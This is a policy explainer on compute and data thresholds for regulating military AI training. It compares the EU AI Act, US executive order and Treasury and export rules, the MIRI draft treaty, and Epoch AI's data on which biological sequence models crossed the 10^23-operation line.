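# Compute and Data Thresholds for Training Military AI Models

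## What a training threshold is and why it might differ by domain

A training threshold is a rule that attaches legal consequences to an AI model once its training exceeds a stated amount of compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, written as a power of ten, such as 10^25 operations. Most thresholds treat all large models alike. A domain-specific threshold applies only to models trained on, or meant for, one field, and it can be far lower. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for models of biological sequences at a thousandth of its general one. States negotiating over military AI could in principle set similar thresholds for models used in cyber-offence, weapons targeting and intelligence. Whether these would work depends partly on what a compute figure measures.

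### How training uses up operations

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern. At the start of training, these numbers are close to random. The developer feeds in data in small pieces called tokens, which in text are words or parts of words. The computer compares the model's output with the right answer, which for a language model is usually the next token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Each addition or multiplication in this process is one operation. Legal texts often use the term FLOP, for floating-point operations, after the number format that most AI chips use.

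The figure counts total operations, not operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed.

For the commonest type of language model there is a shortcut:

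C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 operations. About 3,200 A100s could do that in a week at their rated speed. Real training runs often reach only half that speed, so 6,400 chips is a more realistic estimate.

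The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same formula and several worked examples. In one, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23 operations. In another, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model took more compute because its developer trained it on far more data. A small model can therefore exceed a limit on operations that a larger one stays under, which matters for military models that have to fit on a drone or a missile.

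The formula suits dense transformers, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. For other models, developers can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, how long they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. In the European Commission's worked example, an image model that took 200,000 hours of A100 time used about 10^23 operations. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. An outsider who knows what chips a site has and how long they ran can use this method to check the total without seeing any training data, but can't use it to find out what the model learned from.

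### Pretraining, fine-tuning and distillation

Developers usually train models in stages. In pretraining, they train a model on a large, broad dataset so that it picks up general knowledge. A model that is then trained further for a special purpose is called the base model. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it normally uses a smaller, more specialised dataset. For example, an intelligence agency might download an openly released base model and fine-tune it on intercepted messages. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, and gets much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

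All of this makes the operations somewhat hard to count. Fine-tuning typically took around 1% of the compute of pretraining when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, although they cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Developers of reasoning models have since put much more compute into the later stages. Heim and Koessler would count pretraining alone, partly because many different people fine-tune the same base model and nobody could keep re-measuring it. The European Commission also counts fine-tuning when deciding whether a model passes its highest threshold, but it leaves out the compute used to train the larger "parent" model in distillation. New York's legislators originally covered distilled models in their AI law but removed them in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s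 Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A small military model distilled from a huge civilian one would appear to have taken little compute under either approach.

### Why regulators count compute

Regulators want to know what a model can do, but nobody can say with confidence until the model exists. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that they would prefer to limit capabilities but settle for limiting compute. A developer has to plan the model's size (N), the amount of training data (D) and chip spending before a large run begins, so the compute figure is available while there is still time to act on it.

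More capable models have also tended to use more training compute. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and the size of its prediction errors. Practical skills improve less smoothly as compute increases. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. How closely ability still tracks compute is disputed.

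A high threshold also spares universities and small companies the cost of compliance. This matters less in an agreement between states, because a defence ministry can more easily afford to comply. A model that a ministry can train cheaply may also be what the other side is worried about.

Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of the finished model then inform what the developer must do about the risks. They concede that some high-compute models will turn out harmless and some low-compute ones dangerous. Such errors are more tolerable in a filter followed by evaluations than in a ban based on compute alone.

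### Reporting thresholds and caps

A reporting threshold is a figure above which a developer must tell an authority about a model but may still train it. A cap is a figure above which nobody may train. Almost all existing thresholds are of the reporting type, usually with some safety duties on top. These are the main general ones in law in December 2026:

| Law | Threshold | What it requires above that figure | Status |
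| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue over $500 million also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Much the same as California, with the same revenue test | Signed March 2026, in effect from 1 January 2027 |

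Illinois has also adopted the 10^26 figure. In the EU, a model that passes 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut that presumption.

The EU comes closest to forbidding something. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But that power applies to products on the market, and an army can use a targeting model without putting it on the market. The EU AI Act also exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. California relies on disclosure. In the system described in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), companies design their own risk practices and publish evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims.

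Setting the threshold at the wrong level has fairly minor consequences under rules like these. No model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when the 2023 order introduced that figure. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and the Center for Data Innovation cites a projection of roughly 30 such models by 2027. If the threshold doesn't change, more companies will have to file paperwork. The EU's 10^25 figure has the same problem. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Under a cap, the same error would affect which models states are allowed to build, and rivals would fight over every revision.

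### What draft treaties do about narrow models

Caps on training compute exist only in proposals so far. Miotti (2023) proposed an early one in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* and revised it in September 2025. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists thresholds suggested by several groups, including 10^24 operations by Trager and others and 10^25 by the campaign group PauseAI. Diplomacy is more modest. The EU supports an initiative led by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety, and Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the US government opposes international regulation.

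The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is detailed enough to test against a military case. It would ban every training run above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art when they wrote the draft, used 3 × 10^24. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to report the run in advance, open all its code and training data to an international technical body, and then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect would be limited to 10^23 operations. Below 10^22, developers could train without telling anyone.

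The draft's rules formally cover narrow models too, because they define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. A state would therefore need the inspectors' approval to train a tank-recognition model with 10^23 operations. Other provisions loosen this considerably. The head of the technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities judged safe, in some cases above 10^24 operations. Research on specific applications, including "robotics for specific tasks", remains unrestricted. In their notes, Scher and colleagues say they want to narrow the definition of AI to exclude "obviously-safe" systems such as spellcheck or image recognition.

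These choices are sensible for a treaty about superintelligence, since no one expects an image classifier to become superintelligent. But image recognition is one of the first things negotiators of a weapons treaty would want to discuss, because targeting systems use it to find targets. The EU's rules also exclude some narrow models. The Commission treats 10^23 training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it generates language, or makes images or video from text. But it puts models that only play chess or forecast the weather outside that category even at 10^24. A model that only identifies vehicles in satellite photographs would presumably be excluded too, even without the military exemption.

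The MIRI draft is also more lenient towards military sites in some respects. Inspectors could have less physical access to sensitive facilities, such as the data centres of militaries and intelligence agencies, and rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues still insist that someone verify that no prohibited training happens there. None of the fifteen articles, as outlined in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), sets a separate limit for military models. The closest thing is a proposed first step towards the treaty, in which the United States and China would promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Because that promise covers only use, either country could train a model for such attacks without breaking it.

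Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap much like MIRI's and asks when states should relax it. Finke lists military AI and the failure of mutual deterrence among the dangers that signatories might want to reduce, but considers only a single limit for all training. Finke also points out that models would keep improving under a cap as algorithms and training data improved. For limits on military AI, better data is the harder problem, because a state allowed a fixed number of training operations can use all of them on carefully chosen military material.

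A military model could fall well below a general training threshold. Suppose a signals agency trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of intercepted messages. By the formula, that takes 6 × 10^20 operations, about a seventeenth of the level at which the MIRI draft starts monitoring. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored is equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, it would finish the training in under eleven hours. Only testing can show whether so small a model would be good at its task, and the answer probably differs between fields. Recognising vehicles may need little compute, while breaking into a defended network may need the broad skills of a large general-purpose model.

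Negotiators could lower the general threshold until it covered the signals agency, but at 6 × 10^20 operations it would also cover many university labs and small companies. A domain-specific threshold avoids this by applying the low figure only to a particular kind of data or purpose. The drawback is that verifiers can no longer judge a state's compliance from chips and running times alone, because they also need to establish what the model was trained on. The MIRI draft would require that kind of access only above 10^22 operations, while a military domain threshold would require it for much smaller runs, on data that is often classified.

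## Existing rules that set limits by data or by use

No law yet sets a training threshold for military models, so anyone drafting one has to work from rules that governments wrote for other purposes. Most of these rules are American. Some set a low compute threshold for models trained on a particular kind of data. Others apply an end-use test, which depends on what a model is designed or intended for, regardless of its size.

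### The biological clause in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) told the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could do serious harm. Section 4.2(b) told the department to decide which models companies had to report. Until it did, section 4.2(b)(i) required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23.

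The reporting rule for biological models applied when a model met both the data and compute conditions. The compute condition counted all training compute, not just the domain compute (the part spent on biological data). If a company spent 1.2 × 10^23 operations training a model, 60% of them on protein sequences, the domain compute was 7.2 × 10^22, which is below the threshold, but the company still had to report. The order defines 33 terms, but not "primarily" or "biological sequence data".

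A company over either line had to give the government three sets of facts on an ongoing basis:

- its training activities, under way or planned, and how it protected them against tampering and theft
- who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters), and how they were guarding them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report any test results they already had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

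Nothing on this list expressly required a company to describe its training data. Each developer decided for itself whether its data was primarily biological, and if it decided it was not, it had nothing to file below 10^26. That is tolerable in a domestic reporting scheme, where a company gains little by lying, but a state hiding a weapons programme would gain a lot.

The clause also fits badly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which required a model to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. A protein model with 3 billion parameters meets none of these requirements. The stopgap covered "any model" above the threshold, which suggests that the developer had to report it anyway, but a company's lawyers could have argued otherwise. A rule that borrows the clause for targeting models, which are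 often just as narrow, should not rely on definitions written for general-purpose models.

A separate rule required reports of large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second at a single site, or about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the 16-bit precision common in training. At full speed, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in under twelve days. About 100 H100s would perform 10^23 in the same time, but a cluster that small did not have to be reported. The government could therefore compare developers' reports on the largest general-purpose models with a record of who owned enough chips, but for biological models near the 10^23 threshold it had to rely on the developers' reports alone.

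### Cyber stayed at the general figure

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model gave "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" as an example of harm. But the order set no lower compute threshold for models trained on exploit code or other hacking material.

The closest rule is section 4.2(c), which required the Commerce Department to propose regulations making American cloud companies report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. As a stopgap, section 4.2(c)(iii) presumed that a model had this potential if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster above the threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

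The presumption did not depend on training data. It would not have applied to a model that a foreign group trained only on exploit code using 10^25 operations. It also covered only clusters "physically co-located in a single datacenter", so splitting a larger run between two sites might have avoided it.

Section 4.2 does not explain why biology got its own threshold and cyber did not. One plausible reason is that in 2023 hacking ability seemed to come with general skill at code and language, so a general threshold would cover the dangerous models. Models of DNA and proteins were a separate and much smaller kind. The order has no figure that a negotiator seeking a low threshold for cyber-offence could copy.

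### How the reporting line ended

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also controls exports, was responsible for collecting the reports. It sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed making the reporting routine in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register at 89 FR 73612.

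Under the proposal, companies would notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer met the threshold would keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed.

This scheme did not cover models trained primarily on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold of 10^23. BIS wrote that these would "be addressed in a separate survey" but gave no date, and it is unclear whether BIS ever sent one. BIS treats survey answers as business secrets, so outsiders would not have seen the results anyway. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized its proposal, so the biological threshold lasted less than fifteen months and never became a permanent regulation.

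Arms controllers should also consider why BIS wanted the reports, because a reporting threshold can help a government find models for its own military as easily as it can help restrain anyone. BIS's legal power came from the Defense Production Act, which is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the armed forces. BIS argued that manufacturers of tanks, missile launchers, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that dual-use foundation models could improve all these products. The reports would help the government decide whether it needed to "stimulate development" of such models. BIS also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities that adversaries might use.

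### The Treasury's rule on investment in China

A second American rule has lasted longer. Since 2 January 2025 the outbound investment rule has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. Depending on what the company develops, an American investor must either stay out or notify the government. The Treasury Department's regulations at 31 CFR 850.217 (notification) and 850.224 (prohibition) treat AI this way:

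| What the Chinese company develops | The rule bars investment | The investor must notify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any AI system | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^23 operations |
| AI trained on "primarily biological sequence data" | Above 10^24 operations | Above 10^23 operations, under the general line |
| AI for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use | If designed exclusively for such use, or if the company intends such use | If designed for such use, but not exclusively |
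| AI for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Not on this ground alone | If the company intends such use |

The rule sets no compute threshold for military or intelligence models. Its examples of military use include weapons targeting, target identification, combat simulation and military decision-making. Its examples for intelligence and surveillance include features such as mining text or audio, recognising images and tracking locations. An American could not invest in a Chinese company that built the previous section's small model, trained on intercepted messages, for an intelligence service, however little compute the training took.

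The rule is again lighter for cyber, requiring only a notice for investment in a company that makes penetration-testing tools. These tools are meant for breaking into a network with the owner's permission to find its weak points, but they also work without permission. A hacking model meant for the Chinese army would presumably count as military and fall under the ban.

An investment can also be prohibited because of who the developer is. If a Chinese company is on certain US government lists, including BIS's Military End User List, the rule prohibits investments in it that would normally require only a notice. For example, investing in a listed company that trains a translation model with 2 × 10^23 operations would break the rule, even if the model were harmless.

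### How the Treasury chose its figures

In its 2024 final rule, the Treasury Department set the notification threshold at 10^23 operations. It had proposed 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25, and no commenter expressed a preference among them. Treasury said it chose 10^23 after looking at how many publicly known Chinese models each figure would cover. The threshold was at the lower end of the range for large models released up to then.

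The Treasury had proposed three possible thresholds for the ban: 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Several commenters wanted 10^26, the least restrictive, partly because it matched Biden's order. One pointed out that developers had already trained some widely available commercial models with 10^25. The Treasury chose 10^25 in general and 10^24 for biological models after considering the order's figures, advice from government experts, likely growth in computing power, and the number and origin of existing models at each level. It noted that these thresholds would cover several models from China, including some biological ones.

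This is a reasonable way to choose a figure for an investment rule that aims to cover a manageable number of companies, but the figure is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. The Treasury did not identify anything that a biological model trained with 10^24 operations can do and one trained with 10^23 can't. One commenter argued that biological models should need only a notice, because the link between training compute and biological risk was inconclusive. The Treasury imposed the ban without directly answering that point.

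The two American rules also differ in how far they lower the threshold for biology. Biden's order set the biological threshold a thousand times below the general one, while the Treasury's ban sets it only ten times below. Part of the difference comes from their purposes, since a threshold that is too low does more harm in a ban than in a reporting requirement. But negotiators who cite "the biological precedent" for a military threshold should say which rule they mean, because the choice changes the resulting threshold by a factor of 100.

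The Treasury expects to revise its figures as AI develops and must review them periodically. It may have to revisit them by March 2027, when rules are due under the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 to put controls on outbound investment into statute.

### Deciding what a model is designed for

Several commenters asked the Treasury Department to drop the end-use tests and rely on compute alone. It refused, because a system built for a military purpose matters to national security at any size. Compute is still easier for investors to check, because a start-up can tell them how many operations a training run took but may not be sure of its model's purpose.

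The Treasury Department declined to define "design" beyond its ordinary meaning. It listed some signs for investors to consider:

- where the developer's money comes from
- who its customers are
- how far it has customised the model, and in what way
- how the model performs in testing
- what data it trained the model on

Here training data is one piece of evidence about a model's purpose, whereas under the biological clause it determines which compute threshold applies. A military rule that uses data only as evidence can tolerate some vagueness about which datasets are "military", because other signs help to settle hard cases. The drawback is that two honest people can disagree about the same model's purpose. A rule that uses data as the trigger depends on how it defines military data.

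The wording of the test is also hard to pin down. The Treasury takes "designed to be used" to mean that the developer had a possible military use in view while building the system. "Intended to be used" also covers a system that someone built for another purpose and now means to use militarily. An investment requires a notice if the system was designed for military use among other uses, but is banned if the system is intended for military use. The notice requirement therefore seems to cover only the few cases in which a developer kept military customers in mind but has no present intention of serving them. The Treasury observed that the compute threshold sometimes spares investors from having to judge design at all. That helps with large models, but a small targeting model falls below the threshold, so investors have to judge it by purpose alone.

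Commenters also asked the Treasury Department to distinguish between offensive and defensive cyber tools. It didn't do so directly, but it added an exception for companies that fine-tune or configure someone else's model only for their own internal, non-commercial use. A Chinese bank could adapt a model to protect its own network without triggering the rule on that basis. The exception doesn't apply if the purpose is penetration testing, digital forensics, control of robots, or military, intelligence or surveillance work. A bank that adapted a model to find holes in its own network by attacking it therefore wouldn't qualify for the exception, even though its purpose is defensive.

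The end-use test handles fine-tuning in general better than a compute figure does. The rule counts "substantive modification" of another developer's model as development, and the Treasury gives the removal of safeguards as an example. A company that adapts an openly released base model for targeting is therefore developing a military AI system under the rule, even if the fine-tuning took a negligible number of operations. A threshold that counts only the new operations would not cover that work.

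The drawback of this approach is that it also covers civilian technology. Makers of medical robots and cars asked to be excluded from the category for controlling robots, but the Treasury refused because the same technology could serve an army. It also rejected a licensing scheme under which companies could show that their AI would not reach military users. It thought reviewing deals one by one would take too much time and staff, and doubted that many would be approved.

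The test is workable because investors do most of the checking. An American investor must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", which can include asking for contractual assurances and watching for evasive answers. Investors have some leverage, because a company that wants their money has a reason to disclose its records, and they can invest elsewhere if it refuses. A government that gets evasive answers from a rival's defence ministry has much less leverage, because the treaty is about the only thing it can withdraw from.

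### Export rules on the chips used for training

The United States also restricts the chips on which foreign developers train models. In a policy statement of 13 May, BIS (2025) warned that exporters may need a licence to send advanced chips to a cloud company if they know that the company will use the chips to train a model for a party headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. American citizens and companies may also need a licence to assist with such training.

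The statement gives no compute figure, so it covers small models as well as large ones. Whether it applies depends on the exporter's "knowledge", and exporters may not deliberately avoid finding out. BIS can also put a foreign company that trains such models on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, even if the company has broken no export rule.

A newer policy on direct sales to China also sets limits by purpose. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows sales of some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, on a case-by-case basis. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the conditions bar military and military-intelligence users, including by remote access, and require the buyer to screen its customers for such users. Once the chips are sold, compliance depends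 heavily on how well a data centre in China polices its own customers.

In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a different approach to remote access, a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in embargoed countries or whose ultimate parent is. The requirement applies regardless of what those companies train.

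The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a BIS measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At half their rated speed, these would reach 10^23 operations in about three days and 10^24 in about a month. They would finish training the model that used intercepted messages in less than half an hour. The rule may well hamper a Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model abroad, but it would hardly affect one training a small military model.

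Some of the drafting is still worth borrowing. The threshold applies across "linked data centers" that share work as one system, which makes it harder to split a large operation between sites, as section 4.2(c)(iii) of Biden's order allowed. It also covers a data centre that changes customers after the chips have arrived. BIS probably chose the location of the customer's headquarters as the trigger because a cloud company can look that up, but can't easily find out what a model is for.

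The same rule removed a compute threshold from export law. In January 2025, the Biden administration placed controls on the weights of unreleased models trained with 10^26 operations or more. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the wider regulation containing these controls. The November rule formally deletes them, according to Morrison Foerster.

These rules restrict who can have military AI, and none of them treats it as a danger in itself. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) include a July announcement that the United Arab Emirates, as a defence partner, would get easier access to American technology. BIS lifted restrictions on support for the country's drone programmes and approved its government to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. A treaty would have to apply the same limits to its signatories' partners as to other countries.

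### Military exemptions

Domestic AI laws usually do not cover the armed forces. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts exclusively military systems, whoever operates them, so a private contractor's targeting system is as exempt as an army's. Because the exemption is limited to exclusively military systems, the Act still covers a system sold for both civilian and military use, and it covers a military system if the police start using it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a binding treaty, excludes national defence entirely.

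The American rules leave similar gaps. The reporting duty for models in Executive Order 14110 applied to companies, so a government laboratory training its own model did not have to report it. The order also exempted AI in national security systems from its planned red-teaming guidelines. It directed the Secretary of Defense to pilot the use of AI, such as large language models, to find and fix vulnerabilities in government software, while companies had to report the results of tests of their models' ability to find vulnerabilities. The Treasury Department's investment rule likewise exempts the official business of the US government, including work by its contractors.

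### Joining a compute figure to a military purpose

American regulators set a compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences and an end-use test for military AI. These choices fit their aims. Most work on biological sequences is legitimate, so a threshold helps regulators pick out the few large models that deserve attention. The Treasury wanted no American money in Chinese military AI, and a compute threshold would have implied that investing in models below it was acceptable.

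States negotiating with each other, by contrast, would each already have military AI and expect to keep some of it. A test of purpose alone would cover every model in a defence ministry without limiting their size. A cap would need the end-use test, or a definition of military data, to select the models, and a compute figure to limit them. The Treasury's rule includes both an end-use test and a compute figure, but it covers any model that meets either condition. A military cap would have to require both, as the biological clause does for data and compute.

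A threshold for training military models would also have to bind states. The existing rules apply to companies, investors and exporters, and a government enforces them against parties under its jurisdiction or dependent on its technology. None of them limits what a state may train for itself.

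## What the biological threshold caught and missed

Developers of biological models publish much of what they build, so outsiders can check roughly which models the 10^23 threshold in Executive Order 14110 would have covered. Outsiders can't do this for military models, which makes the biological record the best available evidence of what a low, domain-specific threshold would catch and miss.

### One model above the line

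*Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, published in 2024 within months of the order, was an early check on the threshold. It came from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models and their training compute. The researchers collected nearly a hundred biological sequence models from literature surveys, benchmark leaderboards and lists of popular downloads. They had training compute figures for 46 of these models, which were released between 2018 and 2023.

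The only model known to have exceeded the threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters that Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained on 1 trillion tokens. By the formula, that takes 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold and roughly as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 took three years earlier. Because the developers were in China, the American reporting requirement could hardly have applied to them.

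Over a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Epoch AI also found that training compute in the field had grown 8 to 10 times a year over the previous six years. It excluded the smallest runs from this estimate because a single trend fitted the full dataset badly. At that growth rate, successors to those models would have crossed the threshold within about a year.

Compute growth slowed for the largest biological models. *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) extended Epoch AI's database to more than 360 models and reported rapid growth from 2017 to 2021, then a relative slowdown. Had compute kept growing ninefold a year after xTrimoPGLM-100B in mid-2023, the largest biological model of February 2025 would have used about 2 × 10^25 operations. The actual largest model, a DNA model called Evo 2 from the Arc Institute in California,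 used 2.25 × 10^24, roughly a tenth of that.

### The count in 2026

*Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre announced in August 2026, surveys 480 biological models. Most come from Epoch AI's database as of January 2026, and only 150 have compute figures. Among those 150, the median model used 2.65 × 10^20 operations, and three-quarters used less than 7.5 × 10^21. The threshold is nearly 400 times the median.

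At most about 37 of the 150 models can therefore have crossed 10^23 operations. The true number is probably much smaller, since 7.5 × 10^21 is only about a thirteenth of that threshold. The survey's average implies that all 150 models together used about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. Evo 2 accounts for almost a quarter of that, so no more than eight models can have passed 10^24.

At least five published models exceed 10^23, and three of them also exceed 10^24, the level at which the Treasury Department bars American investment in Chinese biological AI. The table sets them beside two well-known models that fall short:

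| Model | Developer | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of the 10^23 threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Arc Institute, US | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22.5 |
| EDEN, 28 billion parameters | Basecamp Research, UK, with Nvidia and others | about 1.6 × 10^24 | 16 |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | EvolutionaryScale, US | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10.7 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Tsinghua University and BioMap, China | about 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
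| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind, UK | 1.38 × 10^23 | 1.4 |
| Evo 1, 7 billion parameters | Arc Institute, US | about 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| RFdiffusion | Baker laboratory, US | 2.14 × 10^20 | 0.002 |

The figures for AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion come from *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. The figures for EDEN and Evo 1 are calculated with the formula 6 × N × D. The Decoder's *UK startup turns planetary biodiversity into AI-generated drug candidates* reports 9.7 trillion DNA tokens for EDEN, and *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* gives 300 billion for Evo 1.

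ESM3 comes in three sizes, and anyone can download the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 1.07 × 10^24 operations to that small version, but that figure is for the 98-billion-parameter version. By the formula, one pass of the small model over the 771 billion tokens the paper cites would take about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, and even ten passes would stay below the threshold of 10^23. The threshold would therefore have covered the 98-billion-parameter version, which EvolutionaryScale keeps on its own servers behind a safety filter, but missed the small one that anyone can download and run.

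Few of the five developers above the threshold would clearly have had to report. Two are outside the United States, and Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. The order required "companies" to report, but the Arc Institute is a nonprofit, and it released Evo 2 a few weeks after President Trump revoked the order. EvolutionaryScale, an American start-up, is the developer that would most clearly have had to report.

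The threshold spared most developers of biological models. Epoch AI's *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models* covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024, most of them from developers in the United States and China. Universities produced the vast majority, and few university groups can spend the millions of dollars that a run of 10^24 operations costs. Companies are much more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI considers notable.

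Outsiders can estimate a model's compute only roughly, so it can be hard to tell which side of the threshold a model near it falls on. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* defines its best grade of estimate, "confident", as having a 90% chance of being within a factor of three. The next grade allows a factor of ten. For DNABERT, an early DNA model, counting operations gives 8.1 × 10^19, while working from the chips and training time gives 1.4 × 10^20. A "confident" estimate for AlphaFold 3 would be consistent with anything from about 5 × 10^22 to 4 × 10^23.

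Developers know their own figures better, but a modest allowance for error can still matter. If the rule allowed a 30% margin, as the European Commission does, a developer whose true figure was 1.38 × 10^23 could declare 0.97 × 10^23 and stay under the threshold.

### Models that fall between the categories

Some models fall outside the biological threshold because too little of their training data is biological. Meta used more than 10^23 operations to train Galactica-120B, a language model for science released in 2022, and included large biological databases such as UniProt, a catalogue of proteins. Most of the training data was text, though, so Epoch AI concluded that Galactica probably fell outside the biological clause. With biological data making up less than half of the total, training would have had to pass 10^26 operations before anyone had to report the model.

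A larger language model could train on every known protein sequence, and those sequences would make up only about a seventh of its data. Epoch AI counted about 7 billion known sequences, which come to roughly 1.4 trillion tokens at one token per amino acid. A developer training a language model with 10^25 operations would typically use around 10 trillion tokens in total.

The domain compute of such a model would be about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. That is fourteen times the biological threshold, more than twice what xTrimoPGLM-100B used in total, and more than any specialist laboratory had put into biology by 2024. The developer would still have had nothing to report, because the threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, and this model would have used even more compute on other data. The extra text might dilute what the model learned about proteins, or it might help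 by adding the scientific literature.

The EU has the opposite problem with ESM3, which used about ten times the compute in the Commission's test for a general-purpose model but produces proteins rather than language, images or video. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* suggests reading "language" broadly enough to include the language of proteins, but that reading seems strained. The American clause covers the largest ESM3 without reinterpretation because it names the type of training data, which is an advantage of a domain-specific threshold over a general one.

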